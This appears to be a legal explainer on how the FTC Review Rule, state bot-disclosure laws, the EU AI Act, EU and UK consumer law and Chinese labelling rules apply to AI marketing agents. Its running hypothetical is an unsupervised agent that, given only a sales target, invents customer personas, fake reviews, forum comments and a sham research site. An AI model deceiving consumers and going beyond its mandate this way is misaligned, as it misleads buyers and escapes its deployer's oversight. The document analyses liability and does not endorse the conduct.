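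Under section 465.2(d), a seller is not responsible for fake reviews that result from a general request to its customers for reviews. The exemption does not cover requests sent only to customers the seller believes are happy. A seller whose agent predicts which customers will give five stars and emails only those would therefore lose it. The Rule does not ban such selective requests, but they may be deceptive under Section 5.

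### Insiders, and whether software is an "agent" (section 465.5)

Section 465.5 covers praise from people who work for the company. It is the only part of the Rule that requires a disclosure:

- Officers and managers must disclose their role when they review the company's products.
- A business that spreads testimonials from its officers, managers, employees or agents must make sure they disclose the relationship, if the business knew or should have known about it and the audience cannot already tell.
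- Managers who ask employees, agents or their own close relatives for reviews must tell them to disclose the connection, and must act if they learn that a review lacks the disclosure.

A phrase such as "my wife's company's" is enough disclosure, and the reviewer does not have to give a name. But FTC staff warn that disclosed insider reviews may still violate Section 5 if they materially raise a product's average rating.

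The Rule does not define "agents", but the FTC explained that it meant only those who do promotional work for the company, such as people at advertising, public relations or review management firms. An AI marketing agent does similar work, but the provision seems to assume that agents are people. For example, it covers managers who ask agents to seek reviews from their relatives, and it requires the person giving a testimonial to be an "individual", which the FTC defines as a single human being. Software is therefore probably not an agent under this provision.

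This makes little practical difference. A review that software writes while posing as a customer already violates section 465.2, and an advertising agency's representative who uses the software is an agent anyway. The Rule may not cover a recommendation from an account that is labeled as software but doesn't disclose that the seller runs it, because the recommendation invents no person or experience. The undisclosed connection can still make it deceptive under Section 5.

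### Fake independence and missing reviews (sections 465.6 and 465.7)

Under the Rule, only individuals can give testimonials, so a recommendation by an invented sleep institute falls under section 465.6. A business may not falsely present a website or organisation it controls as a provider of independent reviews or opinions about a category of products that includes its own. The ban also covers seals of approval that a company invents and awards to itself. It does not apply to consumer reviews on a shop's website.

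"Independent" here means the opinions do not come from a business selling any of the products under review. If the gummy site calls itself independent, a notice naming the seller cannot correct that false claim. If the site only implies independence, a prominent notice might be enough, depending on the site's overall impression.

Section 465.7 bans attempts to prevent or remove a review through groundless legal threats, physical threats or intimidation. It also bans public accusations against the reviewer if the accuser knows they are false or recklessly disregards whether they are true. If an agent answers a one-star review by claiming, without evidence, that the reviewer works for a competitor, that could be an attempt to get the review removed, but it is unclear whose knowledge or recklessness would count.

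A seller that withholds reviews from its website because they are negative or have low ratings also may not present the remaining ones as most or all of those it received. The FTC's evidence that this was common came largely from an investigation of Yotpo, a review management company. More than 4,500 of its merchant clients were automatically publishing only four- and five-star reviews. A seller may filter reviews on other grounds if it treats praise and criticism alike. For example, an agent that rejects complaints about late delivery as irrelevant must also reject praise for fast delivery. Listing positive reviews first does not violate the Rule, but it can violate Section 5 if it makes negative ones hard to find.

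The FTC had also proposed banning the reuse of one product's reviews for a substantially different product. It left that provision, section 465.3, out of the final Rule because it could not resolve commenters' objections, including some to its definition of a different product.

### Followers, likes and views (section 465.8)

Section 465.8 bans selling or obtaining fake signs of popularity on social media, such as followers, likes, views, shares and comments, if the person knew or should have known that they were fake. These signs are fake if they come from bots, hijacked accounts or accounts that do not belong to a real individual. The ban applies only if they also materially misrepresent someone's influence or importance for a commercial purpose.

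The Rule applies even if nobody pays for the fake indicators, because it covers anyone who "procures" them, which the FTC interprets as obtaining them by any means. One consumer organisation wanted the Rule to specify that creating bot accounts is itself a violation. The FTC refused because the illegal act is using the account to follow someone, watch videos or create other false signs of popularity. If the 40 gummy personas followed the brand's account and liked its posts, the seller would probably be violating section 465.8.

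The provision covers only numbers that the public uses to judge popularity, so it applies to a phone farm that adds to a video's public view count. The FTC declined to extend it to hidden measures that influence a platform's recommendations. Hiring influencers who happen to have fake followers does not violate it either.

### How the Rule applies to the gummy campaign

| Part of the campaign | Provision it violates | Facts that would change the answer |
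|---|---|---|
| 25 five-star reviews | 465.2(a): the reviewers do not exist and never took the gummies | If real customers gave true accounts, 465.2 would not apply. A reward for five stars would violate 465.4, and reviews that managers requested from employees would need disclosures under 465.5. |
| 600 forum comments | 465.2(a), for the comments that recommend the gummies as a supposed customer | Comments that promote nothing are probably outside the Rule, as are product facts from an account that openly belongs to the seller. |
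| "Sleep research" website | 465.6, if it offers supposedly independent opinions on sleep products, including the gummies | The Rule would not apply if the site clearly belonged to the seller and made no claim to independence. If it published only general articles about sleep beside an advertisement, 465.6 might not apply, but the Section 5 rules on disguised advertising would. |

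## When the law requires an agent to say that it is a machine

A machine disclosure tells people that the speaker, or the person shown in a picture, is an AI system. It differs from a commercial disclosure, which tells them that a message is advertising or that its author has a tie to the seller. "The company that makes these gummies runs this account" is a commercial disclosure, but readers can't tell from it whether a person or a program is typing. Several US states, the European Union and China require machine disclosures in some situations, but US federal law has no general requirement.

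### The federal position

Section 5 requires a seller to reveal its use of AI only when hiding it would probably mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their decisions. Often, hiding it would not mislead them in this way. If the gummy brand's own account posts a list of ingredients, buyers need the list to be correct, and it doesn't matter whether an employee or a program copied it from the label. Testimonials are different because readers rely on a human having had the experience. If a customer asks whether they are talking to a real person and an agent answers "yes", the statement is false, and probably material if the customer is deciding whose advice to trust.

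Many conversations fall between these cases. Suppose a shopper chats for twenty minutes with a friendly "sleep adviser" called Dana and then buys two jars. The shopper might have trusted Dana less if they had known she was software, but the FTC would have to show that not knowing was likely to affect the purchase. State laws settle some of these questions in advance, but they differ widely in what they cover.

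### California's bot law

California's law dates from 2018 and took effect in July 2019. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* makes it unlawful to use a bot to communicate with someone in California online if the user of the bot does all of the following:

- intends to mislead the other person about the bot's artificial identity
- does so in order to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the communication
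- aims to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote

Pretending to be human therefore does not by itself violate this section. An account with a human name that posts only accurate gummy prices is probably lawful under it, because the account misleads people about its identity but not about the content of its posts.

Section 17940 defines a bot as an automated account where all or substantially all of the actions or posts are not the result of a person. Doublespeed, the phone-farm company, could try to argue that its accounts fall outside that definition because its staff touch up the last 5 percent of its AI content.

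The law's ban covers any public-facing website or application, so a sleep forum with 3,000 members counts, though private email probably does not. Summaries often describe the law as limited to sites with at least 10 million monthly US visitors, but that figure only defines an "online platform", a term the law uses to exempt web hosts and other service providers.

The intent requirement is the hardest part of the law to apply to AI agents. The law covers a person or company that uses a bot to deceive people, and the gummy seller supplied only a budget and a sales target. If nobody at the company knew about the personas, a prosecutor would struggle to prove that anyone intended to deceive. Intent would be much easier to prove if an employee had read the comments and left the agent running.

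A user who discloses the bot is not liable under the section. The law does not require specific wording, but the notice must be clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people the bot deals with. The chapter has no penalty of its own, but the attorney general and local prosecutors can instead use the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

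The California Legislature has not amended section 17941 since passing it. *Bots* (California Legislature, 2025), a bill to rewrite the law, passed the Assembly in June 2025, but a Senate committee held it that August.

### Maine and Utah

The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) applies when a business uses a chatbot "or any other computer technology" to engage in trade with a consumer in a way that may mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking they are dealing with a human. The business must then notify the consumer clearly and conspicuously that they are not. The law has been in force since September 2025 and lists no exemptions. It applies even if the seller did not intend or know about the deception, and even if the AI's identity did not affect the purchase.

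The law's coverage of public posts is less certain. A persona that answers a Maine resident's question about dosage is plainly engaging with a consumer, but one that posts a five-star review and never returns may not be, since nobody is conversing with it.

A breach counts as a violation of the Maine Unfair Trade Practices Act, which the attorney general enforces. CompliancePoint's *Maine's New AI Transparency Law*, a vendor's guide, puts the penalties at up to $1,000. But the statute's chatbot section sets no amount, and the Act's general maximum for an intentional violation is $10,000.

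Utah requires much less. Under its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024, as amended in 2025, a seller using generative AI in a consumer transaction must say so if the consumer clearly and unambiguously asks whether they are dealing with a human or an AI. The question "Are you a bot?" would qualify, but a comment such as "this reads like a bot" probably would not. People in licensed occupations, such as health professionals, must disclose without being asked in certain high-risk interactions.

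Utah cannot enforce its disclosure duties against an agent that identifies itself as AI at the start of an interaction and throughout it. Otherwise, the state's Division of Consumer Protection can impose fines of up to $2,500 per violation. The provisions expire in July 2027 unless the state renews them.

### New York's synthetic performers

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) requires a business that produces an advertisement for its goods or services to disclose any "synthetic performer" in it, meaning a computer-made figure intended to look like a human performer whom viewers could not identify as any real performer. The definition therefore excludes a digital copy of a known actor.

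The notice must be conspicuous and must appear in the advertisement, but the law prescribes no wording or size. It exempts:

- audio advertisements
- advertisements in which AI only translates a human performer's words
- promotions for films, games and similar works, if they use the performer in the same way as the work does
- newspapers, broadcasters, streaming services and other media that carry the advertisement

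New York's synthetic performer disclosure law took effect on 9 June 2026. Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) points out that the duty to disclose depends on whether a synthetic performer appears in the advertisement, not on whether the advertisement misleads anyone. A banner ad for gummies that shows a synthetic woman asleep needs a notice even if it makes no claim about her. *New York Legislation Requires Disclosure on AI-Generated Performers in Advertising*, by Savare, Sterba and Tijani, says the law also covers out-of-state advertisers whose ads reach New York audiences.

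The duty to disclose applies only if the business has "actual knowledge" of the synthetic performer. A seller has that knowledge if it tells its agent to produce videos with AI actors, but it can argue that it lacked that knowledge if the agent chose to make the videos and posted them before anyone looked. This gives an advantage to sellers that don't check what their agents post.

The civil penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The law does not explain how to count violations. If every version of an advertisement is a separate violation, an agent that publishes 300 versions of one video exposes the seller to $1,496,000 in penalties. McDermott's *New York’s synthetic performer disclosure law* notes that the law gives consumers no express right to sue, so enforcement would probably fall to the attorney general. None of the four state laws appears to have led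 to a published enforcement action.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act contains broader duties. In July 2026 the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, but the transparency duties still began on 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking generated content. All of Article 50 now applies.

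The Act divides duties between providers, who develop an AI system or put it into service under their own name, and deployers, who use it under their authority. The gummy seller is at least a deployer.

A provider whose system interacts directly with people must design it so that they learn they are dealing with AI by the start of the interaction. No notice is necessary if this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person in the circumstances. A chat window headed "virtual assistant" on the gummy shop's website might meet that test, but a persona with a first name, a night job and a history of insomnia would not, because the agent invented those details to make her seem human.

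This duty falls on the provider, so a seller that rents a finished agent does not breach it directly when the agent passes as human. But the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat an organisation as a provider if it develops a chatbot in-house and uses it under its own name. A seller that connects a commercial model to its own controlling program has arguably done the same.

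Deployers have a separate duty to label deep fakes, which the Act defines as realistic images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. It is debatable whether the face of a woman who never existed "resembles" an existing person. Deployers must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The gummy seller's "sleep research" articles arguably qualify, since they give health information.

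Text needs no label if it has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The gummy seller cannot use this exception, because its agent publishes without review. A rival whose editor reads every article before publication could leave the label off.

Providers must also mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. This helps a forum that scans posts for such marks, but a member reading a persona's comment would not see them. The duty does not apply to tools that only help with standard editing or do not substantially change the user's input.

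The duties can apply to companies outside the EU. According to the European Commission, a foreign deployer is covered if it foresees that people in the EU will see the output, for example because it posts a deep fake on the open internet. A brand that only commissions an advertising agency and has no control over whether or how the agency uses AI is not a deployer. A brand that specifies AI presenters in its brief would find it harder to argue that it is not a deployer.

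National market surveillance authorities enforce Article 50. *AI Act update*, from Luxembourg's business federation FEDIL, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. EU law on unfair commercial practices applies separately to the same campaign.

### China's labelling rules

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. They combine a label that people can see or hear with one in the file's metadata. AI services must add visible labels to several kinds of output, including text from systems that imitate human conversation or writing. People who post AI-generated content must declare that it is AI-generated and use the platform's labelling tool.

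Platforms must also check content. If they find a metadata label, they tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If they find no label but detect other signs of AI, they mark the content as suspected to be AI-generated. A persona that doesn't disclose that it is AI may therefore still be labeled, which would not happen under any of the US state laws.

### The 40 gummy personas

The table assumes that the personas post text in a forum, under human names, and sometimes reply to other members.

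| Law | Must the personas say that they are software? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Section 5 | Yes, where readers rely on a human having had the experience | An openly branded account that posts only product facts would usually need no machine disclosure |
| California | Yes, if someone at the company intended the deception | Proof that nobody knew about the personas would be a defence, at least until someone found out |
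| Maine | Yes, when they converse with consumers there | Reviews and posts without any exchange are less clearly covered |
| Utah | Only when someone clearly asks | A persona posing as a licensed health professional might have to disclose without being asked |
| New York | No, because the law does not cover text | A video of a synthetic customer recommending the gummies would need a notice |
| EU AI Act | Yes, when they interact with people | The duty is the seller's only if it counts as the provider |
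| China | Yes, with a visible label and a declaration by whoever posts | The service may leave off its visible label if the user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling |

Adding "I am an AI" to a persona's recovery story may satisfy the disclosure laws in California and Maine, but the story is still a fake testimonial under the Review Rule.

### Compelled speech and the First Amendment

A company that objects to a notice required by a state can argue that the First Amendment protects it from having to speak. The government has more freedom to regulate advertising than other speech. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), Ohio had disciplined a lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court upheld the disclosure requirement. A state may require advertisers to include "purely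 factual and uncontroversial information" about their services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court considered two notices that California required from pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion. Licensed centres had to tell clients that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply to this notice because it concerned the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion is a highly controversial subject.

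The notice for unlicensed centres is closer to "I am an AI" because it stated a true fact about the centre itself, that it had no medical licence. The Court still found it unduly burdensome. California had not shown that people were mistaken about the centres, and a two-word billboard would have needed a 29-word notice in as many as 13 languages. A court can therefore strike down a requirement to disclose a true fact if the state cannot show a real problem or demands too much space for the notice.

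A short machine disclosure is in a stronger position because it states a fact about the speaker in only a few words. California, Maine and New York all let the business choose the wording. A challenger could reply that the label makes people distrust true statements, and that lawmakers should have evidence of harm before requiring it. Prescribing a format is risky. In *Kohls v. Bonta* in 2024, a federal court suspended most of a California law on deceptive AI election content, partly because the required label would have filled the screen of the plaintiff's parody video.

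Some of the state laws are more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than others. California's applies to people who set out to deceive, and Maine's to conversations that could mislead, so both states can cite the interest in preventing deception that the Supreme Court accepted in *Zauderer*. New York's applies even if nobody could be misled, so the state would need another justification, such as informing viewers. Some federal appeals courts accept such interests, but the Supreme Court has not settled the question. California's law is more vulnerable when it applies to elections, because political speech, including anonymous speech, has much stronger protection than advertising.

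In comments to the FTC on a separate proposal, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) describe the doctrine as unsettled. They think factual disclosures tied closely to a product may survive a constitutional challenge, but they consider it unconstitutional to make a company characterise its own values. "This account is run by software" is clearly a factual disclosure.

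None of these arguments would help the gummy seller much. The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, so a state may ban the personas without giving the seller the option of labeling them.

### Federal pre-emption and the proposed FTC statement

Federal law can also displace, or pre-empt, state law. Congress can do this expressly, but it did not do so in Section 5. A court would therefore have to find a conflict, either because nobody could obey both laws or because the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one.

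In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which aims to limit state regulation of AI. The order gave the FTC 90 days to explain when Section 5 pre-empts state laws that require changes to "the truthful outputs of AI models" (Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). The FTC took about 200 days. Its commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments on the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (FTC, 2026), which appeared in the Federal Register on 7 July and was open for comment until 31 July. The statement was still a proposal at the end of August, and no final version appears to have followed.

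Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out the FTC's argument that AI companies have stated or implied that their systems try to give users accurate answers, so a company that steers answers towards an ideological objective deceives its customers unless it prominently discloses this. Under this argument, ordinary errors caused by the technology's limits are not deceptive in themselves. The FTC also argues that federal law displaces any state law requiring undisclosed steering, because such a law conflicts with Section 5.

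The FTC's example is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which concerns discrimination. The FTC worries that companies will alter accurate outputs to avoid liability under the law.

Critics dispute that state laws conflict with federal law and that the FTC has the power to declare such a conflict. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation argue that the FTC has not identified any state law that requires deception, and that a policy statement lacks the force of law, so a court would interpret Section 5 itself. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, argues that obeying a state consumer-protection law is not deceptive. Before the proposal appeared, the think tank TechFreedom (2026) pointed out in a letter that state laws on deceptive practices have long been valid unless they are incompatible with federal law.

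Arnold & Porter suggest that the FTC could respond that a state law is an obstacle to Section 5, even without directly contradicting it, if the law pressures developers to alter outputs in ways that are hard to disclose. That argument might work against a law on discriminatory results, but it does not fit a machine disclosure, which adds a true statement and leaves the rest of the answer unchanged. An agent can say that it is software and still give the correct dose of melatonin. The disclosure also helps prevent the kind of deception that Section 5 bans, so it is hard to see how it could obstruct that law.

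The same executive order contains two more serious threats to state notices. It directed the FCC to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would pre-empt conflicting state laws, and it called for a proposal to Congress for a national AI law. If Congress expressly displaced state rules on AI disclosure, Maine's notice requirement could become unenforceable even though it does not conflict with Section 5. A seller whose agent posed as 40 customers would still be subject to FTC enforcement.

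## How European Union and United Kingdom advertising law treats the same campaign

A forum comment about sleep gummies can reach readers in Dublin or Manchester as easily as in Denver. EU law on unfair commercial practices applies to any seller that targets consumers in the EU, wherever the seller is based, and the UK has kept most of these rules since Brexit. Both systems ban businesses from posing as consumers, so the 40 gummy personas are illegal under both, even without proof that they influenced a purchase.

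### Traders and those who act for them

The main EU law on advertising to consumers is the *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005). As a directive, it requires each member state to pass equivalent national legislation, which national authorities and courts enforce.

The Directive regulates traders, meaning any person or company acting for business purposes and "anyone acting in the name of or on behalf of a trader". The gummy seller, any advertising agency it hires and the five influencers it pays are all traders, so each can break the rules in their own right.

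The agent itself is probably not a trader, because "anyone" in the definition of a trader presumably means a person or company. But the Directive still covers every "act, omission, course of conduct or representation" by a trader that is directly connected with promoting a product, and a court would probably treat comments posted by the seller's software as the seller's own. The Directive dates from 2005 and does not address such comments.

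It protects only consumers, so the emails that AI Village agents sent to charities would fall outside it, as would a pitch to a journalist in her professional capacity. National laws on dealings between businesses may apply to both.

### How the blacklist works

Much of the Directive resembles the FTC's deception test. A practice is misleading if it is likely to deceive the average consumer and lead them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. Hiding a message's commercial intent can also be misleading. The average consumer is reasonably well informed and observant, but if a trader targets a particular group, courts consider the average member of that group. On an insomnia forum, that could be someone who has slept poorly for months and badly wants something to work.

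Annex I of the Directive, usually called the blacklist, lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. An authority has to prove that the trader did what the entry describes, but not that the practice misled anyone or was likely to change what they bought. A seller therefore cannot defend a blacklisted practice by showing that the claims it made were true or that readers recognised the pretence. Lawmakers wrote the list this way so that businesses and courts would know in advance what was illegal.

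The list is closed, however. If a practice does not fit an entry, the authority has to apply the ordinary tests and consider the practice's likely effect on consumers.

### The entries that catch invented customers

Point 22 bans "falsely representing oneself as a consumer", so it applies to the gummy personas whether or not they claim to have taken the product. It is broader than the US Review Rule, which probably does not cover a comment that only sympathises with another user's insomnia. The Directive might not cover a single sympathetic comment either, if the comment is not connected closely enough with selling gummies. But an authority could argue that a week of friendly comments followed by a recommendation is one course of conduct.

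In 2019, *Article 3 Amendments to Directive 2005/29/EC* added two entries on reviews. One of them, point 23c, bans submitting false consumer reviews or endorsements, or commissioning another person to submit them, to promote products. It also bans misrepresenting reviews or "social endorsements", such as likes. A seller whose software submits 25 reviews has arguably submitted them itself, although software is not a person the seller can commission.

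The seller could argue from the words "in order to promote products" that it never intended to use fake reviews. That argument would probably fail, because the reviews were meant to sell gummies and the seller set that goal. Unlike the US ban on fake followers and likes, point 23c does not require proof that the seller knew or should have known that the endorsements were fake.

Point 23b bars a shop that displays reviews from stating that they come from people who bought or used the product unless the shop has taken reasonable and proportionate steps to check. The amendment also treats information about whether and how a shop checks its reviews as material, so leaving it out can be misleading. The US Review Rule has no equivalent duty to explain the checks.

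### The "sleep research" website

Point 11 bans editorial content in the media that a trader has paid for, unless the content discloses the payment. In *Peek & Cloppenburg* (2021), a case about a fashion retailer's promotion in a magazine, the EU's Court of Justice held that payment could include things of economic value other than money, such as free use of photographs.

The entry would apply if the gummy agent paid a health blog for a flattering article. It fits the seller's own website less well, since the seller did not pay anyone else to publish the content. The first half of point 22 fits the website better because it bans creating the impression that a trader is not acting for business purposes. If the site says an invented sleep institute recommends the gummies, point 4 could also apply, since it covers false claims of approval or endorsement by a public or private body.

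Point 17 bans false claims that a product can cure illnesses or dysfunctions. "These gummies cured my insomnia" would therefore be illegal if untrue, even in an openly branded post with a prominent disclosure.

### Enforcement in the EU

A national court or authority can order a trader to stop an unfair practice, or ban one that is about to start, without proof of loss, intention or negligence. National law must allow courts and authorities to demand evidence for a factual claim and to treat the claim as false if the evidence is missing or inadequate. The gummy seller would have to support "asleep in twenty minutes" with evidence or lose on that point.

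Fines vary by country. When countries coordinate action against a cross-border infringement, the 2019 amendment requires the maximum fine to be at least 4% of the trader's annual turnover in the countries concerned, or at least €2 million if turnover figures are unavailable. The amendment also entitles consumers harmed by unfair practices to remedies, including compensation. The disclosure rules in Article 50 of the EU AI Act apply separately.

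### Platform labels under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act mainly places duties on online services. Under Article 26, a platform that shows an advertisement must let viewers identify it as an advertisement and see on whose behalf it appears, who paid for it and the main reasons they are seeing it. But the Act defines an advertisement as content that a platform receives payment to promote. The 600 gummy comments cost nothing to post, so these duties do not apply to them.

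Article 26(2) is more relevant. It requires platforms to give users a way to declare that their content is or contains a commercial communication, and to mark declared posts clearly for other users. The article does not require users to make the declaration. The duty to disclose comes mainly from the Directive's rules on hidden commercial intent, so the gummy seller must make sure its agent either uses the platform's tool or discloses the seller's interest in some other clear way.

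Platforms run by companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets are generally exempt, so a small sleep forum may have no such tool. The largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also keep a public archive of advertising. The archive includes posts that users have declared as commercial, but it does not help investigators find personas that never declare anything. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly over failings in its archive.

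### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the Directive with a regulation, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would apply directly in every member state. The Act would keep the existing blacklist and add rules on influencer marketing, manipulative website design and other online practices.

The clearest change for the gummy campaign is that its influencers would have to label each promotional post "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration", according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The "#ad" that FTC staff accept might no longer be enough. Influencers would also have to use the platform's declaration tool, and brands would have to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that their influencers comply.

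The draft defines influencer marketing as traders using their popularity with an audience to promote products for payment. A forum persona with no followers and no fee does not fit that definition but would still break the carried-over ban on posing as a consumer. A computer-generated influencer with a large following might fit if an agency runs it and charges brands for posts.

The proposed Digital Fairness Act's rules on AI agents cover agents that make contracts for consumers. As Dolejš explains in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, a shopper would choose whether to approve every contract, only certain kinds or none. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the draft protects consumers enough in relation to AI agents. A seller's marketing agent would fall under the general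 rules on commercial practices.

The Commission could also investigate some cross-border infringements itself and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. None of this is law yet, because the European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments, still have to agree on a text. The rules would apply 12 months after they entered into force.

### Banned practices in the United Kingdom

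The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced the UK's version of the Directive in April 2025. It lists 32 practices that are always unfair. Many are also on the EU blacklist, including undisclosed paid editorial content and posing as a consumer.

The Act's provisions on reviews are more detailed than the EU's. They ban:

- submitting or commissioning a fake review, or a review that hides the fact that the reviewer received an incentive
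- publishing reviews, or information derived from them, in a misleading way
- publishing reviews without taking reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fake ones
- offering services that help traders do any of these things

A review is fake if it claims to reflect a person's genuine experience but does not. A review invented by software meets that definition. The UK ban on misleading "information derived from" reviews also makes an AI summary easier to classify than it is under the US Review Rule. If the gummy shop's summary mentions a benefit that no customer reported, the UK ban probably applies.

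The US and UK rules on incentives for reviews also differ. The US Rule bans rewards that depend on whether a review is positive or negative. In the UK, a customer who gets a £5 voucher for an honest review must not conceal the voucher, even if the seller never suggested what to write.

### Fines without a court case

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's main competition and consumer regulator, used to need a court order to enforce consumer law against an unwilling company. Under the 2024 Act, it can decide for itself that a company has broken the law. It must first let the company respond to its provisional findings, and the company can appeal the final decision in court.

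The CMA can fine a company up to £300,000 or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a gummy seller with £200,000 in annual sales, 10% would be £20,000, so the £300,000 limit would apply. The CMA can also order a company to compensate customers. Unlike the FTC, it can fine a company for an ordinary misleading advertisement, even on a first offence.

The CMA opened its first investigations under the new powers in November 2025. They covered eight businesses, including the ticket sellers StubHub and viagogo, the AA Driving School and the furniture retailer Wayfair. The CMA was examining mandatory fees, time-limited offers and optional extras selected by default. None of the cases was about AI agents or invented customers.

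The UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began its best-known recent work on fake reviews under the older law. In 2025 it obtained commitments from Google and Amazon to improve how they detect fake reviews and to act against businesses that benefit from them. Amazon's commitments also cover sellers who attach a successful product's reviews to a different product, a practice the FTC left out of its final Review Rule.

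### What the CMA expects of businesses that use AI agents

The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) deals directly with marketing agents. A business is responsible for its AI agent's conduct just as it is for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The gummy seller would therefore be responsible even though it rented the software and never asked for personas.

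The guidance gives the example of an agent running a marketing campaign. The business should design and train the agent to give accurate prices, make only genuine offers and label paid endorsements. Someone with appropriate experience should regularly review the campaign, especially its public statements. If the agent does not consistently get influencers to label their posts, the business should quickly correct the agent's prompts and workflows.

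This requires active supervision, but a person does not have to approve every post in advance. Anyone at the gummy company who had opened the forum during the first week would have found comments from customers who did not exist. Stopping the agent then would have limited the harm and might have persuaded the CMA not to pursue the case, but the comments already posted would still have been illegal.

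The CMA also advises businesses to tell customers they are dealing with AI if this might affect their decisions. This advice is close to the position under Section 5 in the US.

The CMA's guidance is not legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes. A court could reject the comparison between AI agents and employees, but the main alternative would be to hold nobody responsible for advertising that a business had started and profited from.

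### The Advertising Standards Authority

The UK advertising industry also has its own code, which the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) enforces. Online, the code covers paid advertisements and marketing in space a business controls, such as its website and social media accounts.

Advertising must be obviously identifiable as advertising, and a business must not falsely imply that it is acting as a consumer. Advertisers must also hold evidence that a testimonial is genuine, and contact details for whoever gave it, unless the testimonial is obviously fictitious. That exception covers an AI-generated cartoon sheep praising the gummies, but not a realistic AI-generated video of a tired mother, for which the seller would have no genuine testimonial and nobody to contact.

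The code has no general requirement to label AI-generated advertising. An "AI-generated" label could help show that a character is fictitious, but it would not support a claim about how well the gummies work.

The ASA cannot impose fines. It publishes rulings that name the advertiser and can ask platforms to remove advertisements. If a business refuses to cooperate, the ASA can refer it to Trading Standards, the local authorities' consumer-protection service. Bad publicity matters to an established brand, but much less to a seller that can relaunch its gummies under a new name.

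### Where the outcome differs from US law

| Part of the campaign | EU | UK | Main difference from the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sleep research" website | Probably blacklisted, because it hides the seller's business purpose | Same | The FTC would use the Review Rule's ban on false independence, or prove deception under Section 5 |
| 600 forum comments | Blacklisted, because the seller poses as consumers | Same | The personas need not claim to have used the gummies |
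| 25 five-star reviews | Blacklisted as false reviews | Banned as fake reviews | The result is the same, but UK sites that publish reviews must also take steps against fakes |
| 2,000 emails | Individuals must usually consent first | Same | US law lets the seller email people until they opt out |
| Five influencers' posts | Must reveal their commercial intent | Must reveal payment | The result is much the same, though the EU may soon prescribe the wording |

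The contrast is sharpest for the emails. The EU's ePrivacy Directive and the UK's equivalent regulations generally require consent before a business sends marketing email to an individual. A business can email existing customers without this consent if it is offering similar products and they can easily opt out. If the agent collected its 2,000 addresses from public web pages, the campaign would be unlawful from the first message, even if every email was accurate, named the seller and had a working unsubscribe link. Company addresses have less protection, and the UK's consent rule does not cover them.

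The product may also make the campaign illegal. Americans can buy melatonin gummies as a dietary supplement, but in the UK melatonin is a prescription-only medicine, and the law bans advertising such medicines to the public. EU countries differ, and some allow low doses in supplements. An agent that translates a successful American advertisement or posts it on a British forum could therefore break the law even if the advertisement is truthful and clearly labelled, because the seller may not be allowed to offer the gummies there.

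## Liability of the company that deploys the agent

A company cannot avoid liability under Section 5 by showing that its AI agent, rather than an employee, wrote a misleading message. The UK regulator reaches the same result in its guidance by comparing agents to employees. In the United States, the result follows mostly from rules written for human sellers, and lawyers disagree about how far those rules extend to AI agents.

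### The argument for liability

Software is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it, fine it or order it to stop. Powell explains that only a person can be an agent under agency law, the law of people who act for others. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, treats computer programs as "mere instrumentalities" of whoever uses them. Any responsibility for the gummy agent's comments must therefore fall on a person or a company.

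The deception test under Section 5 does not require intent, so a seller can break the law in good faith, although some civil penalties require proof of knowledge. The FTC's July 2026 proposal states that AI products are not exempt from this test, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*.

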